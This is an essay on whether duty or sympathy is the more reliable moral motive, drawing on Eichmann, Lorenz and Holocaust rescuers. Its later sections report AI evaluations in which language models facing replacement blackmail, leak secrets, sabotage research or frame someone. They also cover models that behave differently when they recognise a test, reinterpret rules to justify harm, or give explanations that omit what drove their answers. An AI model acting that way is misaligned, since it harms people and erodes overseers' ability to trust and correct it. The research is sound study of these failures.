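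Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps, explicitly appealed to duty. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), by the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, reports that he told the Israeli police he had lived his whole life by Kant's moral precepts. When Judge Raveh asked him at his trial what he meant, Eichmann gave a roughly correct version of the categorical imperative, Kant's requirement that people act only on principles that could become laws for everyone. He then said that he had stopped living by it when he received the task of carrying out the Final Solution, the Nazi plan to murder Europe's Jews, and had consoled himself by thinking that he was no longer master of his own deeds.

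Arendt thought Eichmann had kept a distorted version of Kant's principle, in which he should act as if his own principle were the same as the lawgiver's. Eichmann called his version Kant "for the household use of the little man". He took the law to be whatever Hitler willed, whereas Kant held that everyone finds the moral law by using their own reason. *Kant, Arendt e o caso Eichmann* (Costa, 2022) also treats Eichmann's appeal to Kant as a misunderstanding of the categorical imperative. A murderer fails Kant's test, even if a superior ordered the murder, because he can't will that others should be free to murder him.

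Arendt thought that Eichmann followed Kant in refusing to make exceptions. He had helped a half-Jewish cousin and a Jewish couple from Vienna, and at his trial in Jerusalem he was still apologetic about it. He took his refusal to help anyone else as proof that he had always acted against his inclinations and so had done his duty. This is a mistake even on Kant's view, because going against an inclination doesn't make an act right. But it is an easy mistake for someone who has learned to expect duty to be unpleasant.

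It is also uncertain whether Eichmann was moved by duty at all. JTA's trial report, *Eichmann Regards Extermination of Jews Gravest Crime in Human History*, describes his testimony that the first mass murders he saw shocked him deeply and that he often asked to give up his work on the transports. The prosecutor quoted an interview from Argentina in which Eichmann had apparently said that he never tried to transfer, but Eichmann called the transcript inaccurate. He was on trial for his life and had good reason to present himself as reluctant and obedient. Arendt thought he believed most fervently in success, and the historian Bettina Stangneth has since used his writings and recordings from Argentina to argue that he was a committed Nazi who was proud of his work.

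According to Nizkor's *Judgment in the Trial of Adolf Eichmann*, the court considered three possibilities: Eichmann felt compelled to obey, though the orders troubled his conscience; he obeyed with indifference, like an automaton; or he agreed with the orders. In the third case, he could have been acting from duty, or he might simply have wanted the Jews dead.

Kantians are right that Eichmann misread Kant, but this does not make a sense of duty any safer to rely on. Someone who is wrong about his duty may feel just as bound by it as someone who is right.

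### Lorenz and the young rats

Konrad Lorenz came to distrust duty because of an experience he had while feeding young pythons. The snakes were just big enough to eat adult mice, and when he was running short of mice, a laboratory assistant suggested young rats instead. A rat the size of a mouse is still a baby, with a round head, large eyes and clumsy movements, and Lorenz was reluctant to kill one. He asked himself whether he was a scientist or a sentimental old lady from an animal protection society, then killed five rats, fed them to the snakes and went home satisfied that he had done his duty. That night he dreamed that he had to kill them again. In the dream they looked even more like human children, and they would not die, but crawled around screaming with paralysed hind legs. The dream came back every night for about a week.

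Lorenz still thought reason permitted the killing, but he said the experience had made him thoroughly suspicious of rational morality. He said he would never again follow it against a deep feeling, because people who do so risk serious psychological harm.

Lorenz's conclusion does not follow. The nightmares show that killing the rats was bad for him, but not that it was wrong. A surgeon who has to amputate a child's leg might have nightmares for much longer. His reaction also seems to have depended on what the animals looked like, a little like that of the jackdaws, which attack anyone who carries something black and floppy. The pythons had been eating mice, and he mentioned no bad dreams about those, though an adult mouse presumably suffers about as much as a baby rat. If he had spared the rats, more mice would have died.

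Lorenz described other feelings that were just as uneven, changing with how well people knew an animal even though its capacity to suffer stayed the same. He sometimes bought half-starved fish, with torn fins and missing scales, to feed to other animals. He gave them no food, because once they started to recover he could no longer bring himself to kill them. He admitted that this was neither noble nor morally responsible. It also amused him that directors of zoological institutes invented scientific excuses for keeping experimental animals alive once they had got to know them.

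These examples are hard to reconcile with a claim Lorenz made later. In *On Aggression* (1963), he asked the reader to imagine killing a lettuce, a fly, a frog, a guinea pig, a cat, a dog and a chimpanzee. He called our growing reluctance "a very precise measure" of the different values we can't help attributing to them. But feeding a fish can make someone more reluctant to kill it without making the fish more valuable. In the same chapter, Lorenz wrote that understanding our animal origins should give us new respect for reason and moral responsibility, because they let us control what we have inherited. This view fits his worries about modern weapons, which let people kill with little reluctance, better than his vow does.

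He could have drawn a more modest lesson from the rats. He had not reasoned very well, since he asked what sort of person he was instead of whether feeding the snakes justified killing the rats. His reluctance was a good reason to think again, and it might have led him to think about the mice too.

### When sympathy picks favourites

The psychologist Daniel Batson has done much to show that people sometimes help others for the other person's sake. In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he explains that "empathic concern", his term for feelings such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness towards someone in need, produces a motive whose ultimate goal is that person's welfare. He therefore had no reason to make sympathy look bad, but some of his own experiments show that it can make people unfair.

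In the first of two experiments in *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (Batson and colleagues, 1995), participants acted as supervisors and decided which of two workers got the more attractive of two tasks. Participants led to feel empathy for one worker were more likely to favour her instead of choosing fairly, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouring her was less fair and less moral.

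In the second experiment, participants heard about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill ten-year-old on a charity's waiting list. They did not know she was fictional. They could move her into a group that would get help immediately, but children with a stronger claim would then have to wait longer. Of the participants told to listen objectively, 33 percent moved her up, compared with 73 percent of those told to imagine how she felt.

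Like Huck, the partial supervisors in the first experiment let sympathy override what they believed was right, but their belief was correct. Sympathy can therefore defeat a good principle as well as a bad one. People may be entitled to be partial, as parents are when they feed their own children first, but the participants were not Sheri's parents and had only thought harder about her than about the other children on the list.

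An unequal split isn't always unfair. *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* describes an experiment in which participants divided real money between themselves and someone else. They normally split it about equally, but after seeing the other person suffer, they were willing to give away over 70 percent. Nobody could complain, because the participants were giving up their own money, whereas the help that Sheri received would have left other children worse off.

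Sympathy for a wrongdoer can also affect how victims judge the injustice. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims' evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes*, 27 participants evaluated divisions of money that gave the other person 90 percent. When they had been led to feel concern for that person, they still thought the division unfair, but their average fairness rating was 2.16, compared with 1.15 otherwise, and their outrage fell from 6.30 to 4.94. This could be good if it led them to forgive a small wrong, but less so if it led them to put up with a large one.

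Kindness can conflict with honesty too. Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis (2017) had participants read a badly written essay and give the writer feedback. Participants who felt compassion for the writer were more likely to tell a kind lie about the essay. If the writer was about to send it to a university, the lie might have made her happy briefly but kept her from getting a place.

People also usually feel empathy more readily for a friend than for a stranger who needs help more. The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued in 1997 that empathy leads people to help mainly because it makes them feel at one with the other person. Batson disputes this explanation, since it would make the help less selfless, but the tendency to feel more empathy for friends does not depend on who is right.

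Sympathy also does not respond to numbers as it should. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people five dollars and let them donate some of it to fight hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Telling people about this tendency made them give less to Rokia but no more to the millions. So making people aware that their sympathy is uneven can weaken it without giving them a better motive.

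### What rescuers say moved them

Examples of failure show how a motive can go wrong, but not how often it leads people to do the right thing. Looking at what motivated people who did something admirable helps answer the second question.

Balwina Piecuch helped save Samuel Oliner's life when he was a Jewish boy in occupied Poland. He became a sociologist, and he explains in YES! Magazine's *Can Love Save the World?* (2001) that he spent his career trying to understand people like her. For *The Altruistic Personality* (1988), he and Pearl Oliner studied 406 people who had rescued Jews from the Nazis, 150 survivors, and 126 people who had done little or nothing to help, according to Kirkus Reviews.

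The Oliners asked what had prompted each rescuer's first act of help. For 37 percent, it was empathy for someone in danger. For 52 percent, it was the norms of a group they belonged to, for instance when a priest or resistance leader asked for help. Only 11 percent acted mainly on their own principles, such as a belief that persecuting innocent people is unjust. Jazwinski and Hill describe a similar classification by Smolenska and Reykowski, who called these motives allocentric, normocentric and axiological.

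Principle seems to come a distant third, but the middle category, rescuers who relied on their group, is hard to classify. A woman who hides a family because her priest says Christians must may sincerely believe she ought to, or she may only want the priest to think well of her. Depending on how many of these rescuers believed they ought to help, the share who acted from duty could be anywhere from 11 to 63 percent. Their behaviour also depended on having a decent group to follow. The same woman might have closed her door if the priest had told his parishioners to obey the occupiers.

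Some rescuers fit more than one category. *Personality Correlates of Heroic Rescue During the Holocaust* (Midlarsky, 2005) quotes Maria N., who sheltered thirty Jews in her home in Poland. She asked how she could not care when she looked into their eyes, and then said she had no choice "but to do the only decent thing". The first remark sounds like sympathy and the second like duty, but she may not have felt any difference between them.

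We should be careful with these findings. In-Mind's *Altruism* warns that asking people why they helped will not reveal their ultimate goals, because they often don't know them or won't say. The Oliners' rescuers were also remembering decisions they had made about forty years earlier, and by then many had probably told the story often enough to settle on a reason.

The definition of a rescuer is another problem. *Roots of Moral Courage* explains that Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial authority, recognises only people who acted from humanitarian concern and took no payment. A study of people who meet this definition can't show how many Jews were saved by people who did it for money. The psychologist Eva Fogelman writes in *The Rescuer Self* that rescuers were so diverse that social scientists should hesitate to generalise about their motives.

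Even honest answers from rescuers would not show which motive is more reliable. Suppose that in one region 3,700 people were guided mainly by sympathy, and 37 of them became rescuers, while 220 were guided mainly by principle, and 11 of them did. Sympathy would account for more than three times as many rescuers, but people guided by principle would have been five times as likely to act. Researchers would also need to know the motives of the people who did not become rescuers. The Oliners' comparison group helps a little. They found that rescuers had more empathy and a stronger sense of connection to others, but also that their parents had taught them that they had a moral obligation to help. So the comparison does not clearly favour either motive. Facing History & Ourselves' *Understanding Rescue* notes that the Oliners thought circumstances mattered as well as character.

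Emergency rescues leave less time for weighing principles. In *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, Rand and Epstein (2014) collected statements by 51 recipients of the Carnegie Hero Medal, which honours civilians who risk their lives to save others. Other people then rated how far each statement described a fast, intuitive decision rather than a deliberate one. They judged the decisions overwhelmingly intuitive, even when the rescuer would have had time to think.

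This suggests that people can do extraordinary things without first reasoning about their duty. It does not show that sympathy moved them, because a lifeguard who has long believed in a duty to save drowning people might also dive in without thinking. The statements came from interviews after the event, and a modest person might say "I didn't think, I just did it" when a reporter calls her a hero. The interviews also covered only people who had received medals for helping, which leaves out anyone whose intuition was to stay on the bank.

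### How each can correct the other

No one has measured how often each motive leads people to do wrong, so any overall answer is partly a guess. Sympathy probably goes wrong more often in small ways, because people feel it most for whoever is nearby, likeable or easy to picture, and less when they are tired or angry. Duty may be more dangerous when it goes wrong, because people can write down a mistaken principle, teach it to thousands of others and apply it to victims they have never met. They may also be proud of how hard it was to follow. But sympathy can contribute to large-scale cruelty too; for example, governments have often won support for wars by telling people about children the enemy has harmed.

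Good principles also spread, and they can help when feelings fail. Bennett thinks that even someone who puts great trust in sympathy should want principles, because they can preserve the best of his feelings for times when he is depressed, angry or selfish. He also thinks people should revise their principles when they can't bear the results. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became almost a pacifist. Owen described a man choking to death in a gas attack, then rejected as an old lie Horace's line that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country.

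Bennett does not give his sympathies "a blank cheque", though. If a sick child clings to his mother and screams at the sight of the doctor, she may be wrong to send the doctor away. She sympathises with the fear she can see, but the child will also suffer if nobody treats him.

Suppose a headteacher enforces a rule that children get no lunch if their parents owe lunch money. She thinks this is fair to the families who pay. One day she sits opposite a seven-year-old girl who is watching the others eat, and can hardly bear it. If she thinks, as Himmler did, that her discomfort only shows how conscientious she is, she will keep the rule. But if she asks what is upsetting her, she will notice that the girl is hungry and has no control over whether her parents pay. Both facts matter and the rule took no account of them, so her sympathy has given her a good reason to change it.

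She might then buy the girl lunch every day and leave the rule alone. That would be kind, but there are eleven other children on the list, including a boy who is rude to her and a girl who hides in the library at lunchtime so nobody will notice. The headteacher feels much less for them. If she asks herself why only one child should eat, the only reason she'll find is that she happened to sit opposite that child. So she feeds all twelve and writes to their parents about the money.

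## Does it matter why an artificial system behaves well?

The headteacher fed all twelve children after asking herself why only one of them should eat. Suppose another school gives its lunch accounts to a computer program, and the program also recommends feeding every child whose parents owe money. Feeding them is right however the program reached its recommendation. But how it did so may affect whether it deserves credit, whether anyone could hold it answerable, and whether its advice will be as good when the school asks about something else. Philosophers have argued mostly about credit and answerability, while researchers who test such programs tend to care more about whether the advice will stay good.

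### Could a machine deserve praise?

Some writers on machine ethics have said that engineers should ultimately aim to build machines that deserve moral praise. Podschwadek (2017), in *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, warns that such machines would be less dependable than ones that could only obey. In his view, an agent deserves praise only if it endorses the moral rules it follows, meaning it considers them valid in themselves. A machine that follows them because its makers hardwired them, or because it fears punishment, does not deserve praise. To endorse a rule, a machine would need beliefs about what is right and the ability to examine and revise them. It could then decide that its rules were incomplete or contradicted one another, and stop following them.

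Podschwadek relies on a version of the reflection condition, so his argument has the same difficulties. If Huck can deserve credit for protecting Jim without endorsing any rule that tells him to, a machine may not need to endorse rules either. Being able to revise a belief also doesn't make anyone likely to revise it. A doctor may ask herself every year for forty years whether it would be wrong to poison her patients, and reach the same answer each time. A machine that can reject rules might reject good ones, but one that can't could do just as much harm by following bad ones. A program that could only obey, for example, would have gone on enforcing the rule that children get no lunch if their parents owe money.

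Podschwadek leaves open whether such a machine would have to be conscious. Carissa Véliz holds that moral agency requires sentience, the capacity to feel. In her view, a being that has never felt pain cannot understand what is wrong with causing it, and a being that feels nothing cannot value anything. *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency* (Behdadi and Munthe, 2020) describes two common arguments for such a requirement. One is that agents need compassion and other feelings to judge a situation properly. The other is that praise and blame lose their meaning if the recipient cannot feel pride, shame or remorse. Opponents reply that we cannot observe other people's feelings directly, and that we already decide who is a moral agent by watching what people do.

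The opponents' reply is weaker for machines than for people. When a neighbour groans, we infer that he is in pain partly because his body is like ours. A program trained on human writing could produce a convincing complaint of toothache whether or not it felt anything. But Véliz's view also has a difficulty. Psychopathic offenders presumably know what pain feels like, and some of them hurt people anyway, so experience of pain is not enough for moral concern. It could still be necessary. A woman who has never had toothache but takes her son to the dentist is not a counterexample, because she has felt other pains. No human example can settle the main dispute, which is whether a reason could motivate a being that had never felt anything.

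The philosopher Christian List uses companies to consider whether an artificial system could be responsible for what it does. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, explains that List considers an agent responsible if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, get the information it needs, and control what it does. A company can meet the first condition by having an ethics committee, although the company feels nothing, and List sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not meet all three. Véliz could answer that the committee's members have feelings. A company staffed entirely by unfeeling programs would be a better test, but people who disagree about whether machines can be responsible would disagree about that company too.

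### What blame responds to

Gogoshin herself sets a lower standard, based on how people hold one another responsible in practice. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays in a sports bar to see the end of a match. When the friend finds out, his resentment stings the man, who is then less likely to break his next promise. But breaking the promise would have been wrong even if the friend had never found out, so the sting is not what makes it wrong. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame mainly train behaviour, and that people are in effect programming one another to follow rules. These practices require that an agent be able to comply with norms, whatever its reasons. A robot that reliably followed the rules could therefore be a responsible member of the moral community. It would still lack what she calls moral autonomy, which she thinks people should develop by other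 means.

Gogoshin is probably right about how much blame works by conditioning, but people also adjust their blame to reasons. If the man had missed the move because he was taking an injured stranger to hospital, his friend would probably stop resenting him on hearing why. If he had turned up on time only to look through his friend's letters, his friend would not be very grateful. We often guess wrongly about one another's reasons, but we try to find out. Gogoshin's standard also seems to make Huxley's clock answerable, since it would reliably do right once wound.

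Behdadi and Munthe think the debate about which conditions make a machine a moral agent is full of conceptual confusion and gives little practical guidance. They propose asking instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume moral agency. The school with the lunch program needs to know whether the program may refuse a child a meal without asking anyone, and who will handle parents' complaints. It can make a named member of staff responsible for every refusal without first deciding whether the program is an agent.

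This is sensible advice, but the program's reasons still matter. How much the school should let the program decide depends on what it will do when circumstances change, which depends on what produces its recommendations now. If it recommends lunch because children are hungry, it should still do so when they are hungry for a new reason, but if it recommends lunch whenever the words "child" and "debt" occur together, it might not, and the school should watch it closely.

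### Moral performance and moral competence

Most recent tests concern language models, programs that learn to write from huge amounts of text. In February 2026, Julia Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan in *Nature* for testing them. UAB Reporter (2026), the magazine of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, explains their central distinction with help from the philosopher Joshua May, a member of the team. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

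*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the terms "competence" and "performance" to the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language from the use of it on particular occasions. Aristotle's man who repeats a whispered Greek sentence gives a good performance without any competence in Greek. The same paper says that competence can also have a stronger sense, which includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and that current language models lack competence in this sense. Haas and colleagues use a weaker sense, in which a model could be competent without caring about anyone, as long as the right considerations produced its answers.

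Even this is hard to establish, because of what they call the facsimile problem. A model may be working through a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training text, and the answer can look the same either way. The old dilemmas are especially poor tests, since models have learned from the questions, the answers and decades of commentary on both. The lunch program may have learned from a hundred newspaper articles about schools that humiliated children over unpaid bills. Its recommendation would then be good, but nobody could tell from the recommendation alone whether the children's hunger had influenced it.

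May and his colleagues therefore want researchers to use questions that are new to the models and to ask each one in many versions. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually acceptable if the purpose is to surprise her with a party. The day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's verdict should change when the party is added, but not when only the day changes. Lorenz's black cloth was a test of this kind, because it kept the jackdaws' trigger but removed the captive.

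Varying the case matters because a single answer fits many explanations. If the program recommends lunch for a hungry seven-year-old, it might be responding to her hunger, her age, the word "lunch" or the friendly tone of the request. Each change rules out some of these explanations. If it still recommends lunch when the child has just eaten a large meal, it was not responding to her hunger. No finite set of changes can rule out the possibility that the program relies on a long list of separate reactions, but that explanation becomes less believable as the program handles more cases that nobody could have anticipated. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, so good test results may not predict their behaviour elsewhere.

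Some models have failed such tests badly. Haas and colleagues describe research in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief reply. Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that morally irrelevant emotional details could shift models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. A smell or a bad mood can affect people's judgements too, so these failures show that the models' competence is unreliable, but not that they have none. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

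Researchers also need a way to mark the answers. If they use another language model, they have to assume that it already has the competence they are trying to measure. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this assumption by checking whether a model picks out the same moral features when researchers change details that should not matter. It generates cases that cover different kinds of moral concern, in social settings that range from close relationships to distant ones. This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. But a model that always overlooked hunger would pass this test, so researchers also need to change details that do matter and check whether the answer changes.

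### Noticing what matters

Many moral tests are too easy because the questions already pick out the facts that matter. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers and found that most used ready-made scenarios of this kind. A typical question might be whether a school should refuse lunch to a hungry girl because her parents owe money. A program that actually managed school lunches would receive a spreadsheet of four hundred children's names, payment dates, allergies and bus routes, and nobody would point out that one of the children was hungry.

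*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared how well models and people identified the relevant features of a case, weighed them and combined them into a judgement. On standard scenarios, the models generally did better than people without training in ethics. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. This suggests that the models' good answers to the standard scenarios depended partly on the writers having already picked out what was relevant.

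MoReBench, which Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to mark a model's reasoning as well as its verdict. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* gives its size as 1,000 scenarios and 23,018 marking criteria, grouped into five dimensions. Philosophers wrote the criteria, which might include considering everyone affected or avoiding harmful advice, and an automated judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Even the strongest models scored only around 60 to 75 percent.

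Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think these scores make the models look worse than they are. The philosophers had listed everything a good answer should mention, while the models had only written answers, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too. On 100 cases, the lists from three leading models covered 83.6 to 89.0 percent of the philosophers' points, although the same models' answers had scored 68.2 to 71.9. In a further comparison, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the philosophers'. Many of the models' extra points concerned practical steps or the limits of what one can know. The two sides added about the same number of points on consequences and harm.

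Zhu and Lazar also found that many of the philosophers' criteria combined several points or required a particular line of argument, although MoReBench had asked for criteria that most good answers would meet. They used language models as editors to make 44 percent of the 11,450 criteria in the public half of the benchmark more general. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

This is a good reason not to treat the original scores as a measure of moral ignorance. A nurse who asks a friend whether to report a colleague does not expect to hear every consideration the friend can think of. But the revised test may be too easy, since it hardly distinguishes between Gemma 3 4B, a small model that scored 89.0, and Claude Opus 4.6, a far more capable one that scored 90.2. Language models also edited the criteria and judged the answers, so they may have favoured the way language models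 write. Listing considerations on request is also different from noticing them in a spreadsheet. Zhu and Lazar accept that a model could write good criteria and still fail in messier situations, and that their results do not settle whether models reach their judgements for the right reasons.

### When the reasons and the choice come apart

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, studied how language models justify their choices. They gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, including whether to steal a drug for one's wife, and collected more than 600 responses. They varied the instructions, asking for a direct answer, step-by-step reasoning, or the answer of a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted the responses into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages think about punishment and their own interests,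 those at the fourth think about following society's rules, and those at the highest two appeal to abstract principles.

About half of human adults reason mainly at the fourth stage, and around a fifth at the highest two. Among the models' responses, 10 percent were at the fourth stage and 86 percent at the highest two. Model size made only a small difference, and the instructions made no significant difference. Scores also hardly varied between dilemmas, with averages from 5.28 for the story about stolen food to 5.61 for the one about a runaway trolley. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral views whatever the problem is, which they call moral ventriloquism.

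The finding about language is fairly clear, but the explanation is less so. A score of six records the kind of reason a response gives but little of its content. A committed Kantian might appeal to universal principles in all six dilemmas and get the same score each time, while saying something different about each. Kasat and colleagues also admit that developers train models to talk about rights and dignity, and that such talk largely defines Kohlberg's highest stages. The models may therefore score highly because the test and their training reward the same vocabulary.

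The models' choices mostly matched the reasons they gave. The association between the stage of the reasoning and the stage of the choice was 0.61, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, regularly gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues assigned to a lower stage. The mismatch was smallest in large models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning.

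Kohlberg's stages classify the reasons for a choice, so assigning a stage to the choice itself is doubtful. A man might steal the drug because he respects life or because he is afraid of living alone. It would be a plainer contradiction if a model produced an argument that the woman's life mattered more than the chemist's property, and then a recommendation to leave the drug in the shop.

A model's stated reasons may not have produced its choice, even when the two agree. Kasat and colleagues cite experiments by Turpin and colleagues (2023), in which models gave fluent explanations that left out what had determined their answers, and similar findings by Chen and colleagues (2025) with more advanced models. Suppose the lunch program has money for only one more meal and tends to pick whichever child is listed first. If the school asks why it picked Amy rather than Zoe, it may write a thoughtful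 paragraph about Amy's needs. But that explanation is more text from the same program, and its training rewarded text that people found convincing. The school could test whether need affected the choice by putting Zoe's name first and asking again.

People misreport their motives too, and the rescuers may have sincerely misreported theirs when they explained decisions they had made forty years earlier. But we usually have other evidence about people, such as what they did when helping was inconvenient. A program is easier to test, however, because a researcher can give it the same case a thousand times without earlier trials affecting later ones.

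Some researchers therefore look for consistency across many answers. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes measuring competence by structural conditions, without using human answers as the standard, and argues that agents built on language models lack the prerequisites for coherent alignment. It presents this as a complement to work by Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), who test whether a model's justification survives critical scrutiny. For example, if the lunch program's justification is that children shouldn't suffer for their parents' debts, a critic could ask whether the school should also let them go on trips their parents haven't paid for. A competent program would find a relevant difference or change its answer about the trips.

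These approaches are attractive because people don't have to agree on the right answers first. A program that abandons its principle whenever the wording changes cannot be relying on that principle. Consistency is not enough, however, since someone who thought poor children deserved to go hungry could apply that view to both lunches and trips.

Developers can also train for consistency. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training models to make the principles they report match how they respond to users. The match also improved on kinds of request that the training had not covered. Such training would make a model's reported principles more useful for predicting its behaviour. It would not ensure that the principles are good, because a model can become more consistent by changing either its reports or its behaviour. Similarly, a man who helps only people he likes could become more consistent by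 admitting it, without becoming kinder.

### Examples of good conduct, or the reasons for it

If good answers can come from many different patterns, examples of good conduct may not teach a model the pattern its developers intended. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this by training two copies of a model. One copy first learned from documents that explained an assistant's cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie, by the value of affordable things. The other learned from documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The conversations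 were consistent with both values, much as the fair prices of Kant's shopkeeper are consistent with both honesty and a concern for profit.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In a test called agentic misalignment, a model manages a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking secrets or endangering an employee. The researchers first trained two models on documents that explained the principles behind good conduct, including why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and then on ordinary conversations that showed such conduct. The rate of harmful acts fell from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in the other. Training on example conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48 and 14 percent.

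Part of the advantage of explaining the principles first may be that a model needs fewer examples. When the researchers supplied far more example conversations with written-out reasoning, the comparison method caught up in one of the models, and both methods brought harmful acts close to zero. With the principles explained first, that model had needed about a tenth as many examples.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The researchers averaged results from three tests in which Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

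| Further training | Rate of harmful acts |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting a similar temptation | 15% |
| Similar examples that also discuss ethics and values | About 3% |
| A set of such examples nearly three times as large | About 1% |

Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked as well as training on the largest set in the table. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, so the model never faced the dilemma itself. This result is more impressive than the others because the training looked so unlike the test. The model also did better on a broader check of its conduct. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests improved the test results but not performance on this kind of broader check. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations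 it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail.

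These are a developer's results about its own models, and the comparison between conduct and reasons is imperfect. To get examples that included reasons, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, which may have made its answers more thoughtful in other ways too. Without a final step in which a model rewrote the advice to better fit the constitution, the rate of harmful acts rose from about 1 percent to 19 percent. The quality of the advice therefore mattered a great deal, and good advice usually involves more than giving reasons.

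### Rules and values

The constitution also takes a position on whether developers should teach rules or values. Li and colleagues describe its underlying hypothesis, which is that good values and judgement carry over to new situations better than unexplained rules. For example, someone who knows only that visitors must not use the back stairs may keep them off those stairs even when the front stairs are on fire. If they also know that the reason is a loose step, they can see that the fire is the greater danger and send the visitors down the back stairs. The opposing hypothesis is that values are too vague to restrain a model, and that more detailed rules would cover more situations.

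Li and colleagues compared the two hypotheses using three versions of the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another also explained the values behind them, and a third added detailed subrules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced harmful acts, but the explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their rules to justify harm. In one model, this happened in 20 percent of cases with the bare rules, 12 percent with the subrules and 2 percent with the explanations. The experiment therefore gives some support to explaining rules, but it doesn't suggest that detailed rules are useless.

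Teaching a model values also raises the question of what it should do if it comes to disagree with them. *Governing AI through character*, a critical study of Anthropic's public texts, observes that the texts allow Claude to disagree openly and to refuse harmful requests, but treat some other disagreement as misalignment. Podschwadek described a similar problem. The developer wants the model to endorse the values it is taught, but not to act on every conclusion it reaches. That seems reasonable while nobody can reliably tell whether a model has found a mistake in its rules or made one itself. It also means that a good refusal partly reflects Anthropic's judgement about which refusals to allow.

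Later training can weaken what a model has learned. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compares models that had learned bare rules, rules grounded in values, and what it calls assigned rules. The models were then trained further with two automated judges, one rewarding helpfulness and the other rewarding adherence to the constitution. In one arrangement, the constitution judge scored only plainly worded requests, while the helpfulness judge scored requests rewritten as mathematics. Models with assigned rules ended at 24.7 to 31.3 percent on the paper's measure, close to their results when rewarded for following the constitution. Models with value-grounded rules ended at 52.7 to 64.5 percent, close to their results when rewarded for helpfulness. Models with bare rules had similar results to those with value-grounded rules. When the judges swapped requests, the results for value-grounded rules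 ranged from 23.9 to 69.5 percent across training runs.

Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived later training, so values that have been explained to a model are not always fragile. The difference may lie in what the later training rewarded. A model may learn to apply a value in new situations and still lose it when training rewards something else. Similarly, a young doctor may understand why patients need time but stop giving it to them in a clinic that pays by the appointment.

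### Does carrying over show understanding?

We would expect a model that understood the reasons it had learned to do well in new situations. Huxley's calculating boy counted as an arithmetician because he could do sums he had never seen. The models that learned from advice about other people's dilemmas likewise avoided harmful acts in situations their training had not described, which memorised answers would not explain.

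But the cheese experiment shows that a model can extend a value to new cases even when the value isn't a good one. The documents about America steered the model's preferences just as the documents about affordability did. The models may still have understood something, since people also apply bad principles intelligently. Extending a value to new cases is evidence that a model has learned some general principle, but it doesn't show whether the principle's moral importance played any part in the result. A model might have learned that hungry children need food, or only that the assistant in stories like this one is the sort that feeds them.

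One of Kutasov and colleagues' results suggests that an AI may behave well partly because it is playing a character. Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research in stories that gave the AI a name other than Claude. They think the model partly stopped playing the well-behaved character it had learned and acted more like the AIs in science fiction. Sabotage is just as harmful under a new name, so a model guided only by the harm would have behaved the same under any name. Still, even under other names, the model misbehaved less than it might have. People also behave better in a role they are proud of, and a nurse may be more patient at work than at home and still care about her patients.

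The school could try something similar with its lunch program by changing the program's name, listing the children in a different order and removing the word "hungry" from their records. It could also add a record for a boy whose parents have paid for every meal this term but who hasn't collected one for nine days, according to the canteen till. No rule about debt applies to him, and nobody has asked the program about him. It would be a good sign if the program mentioned him anyway.
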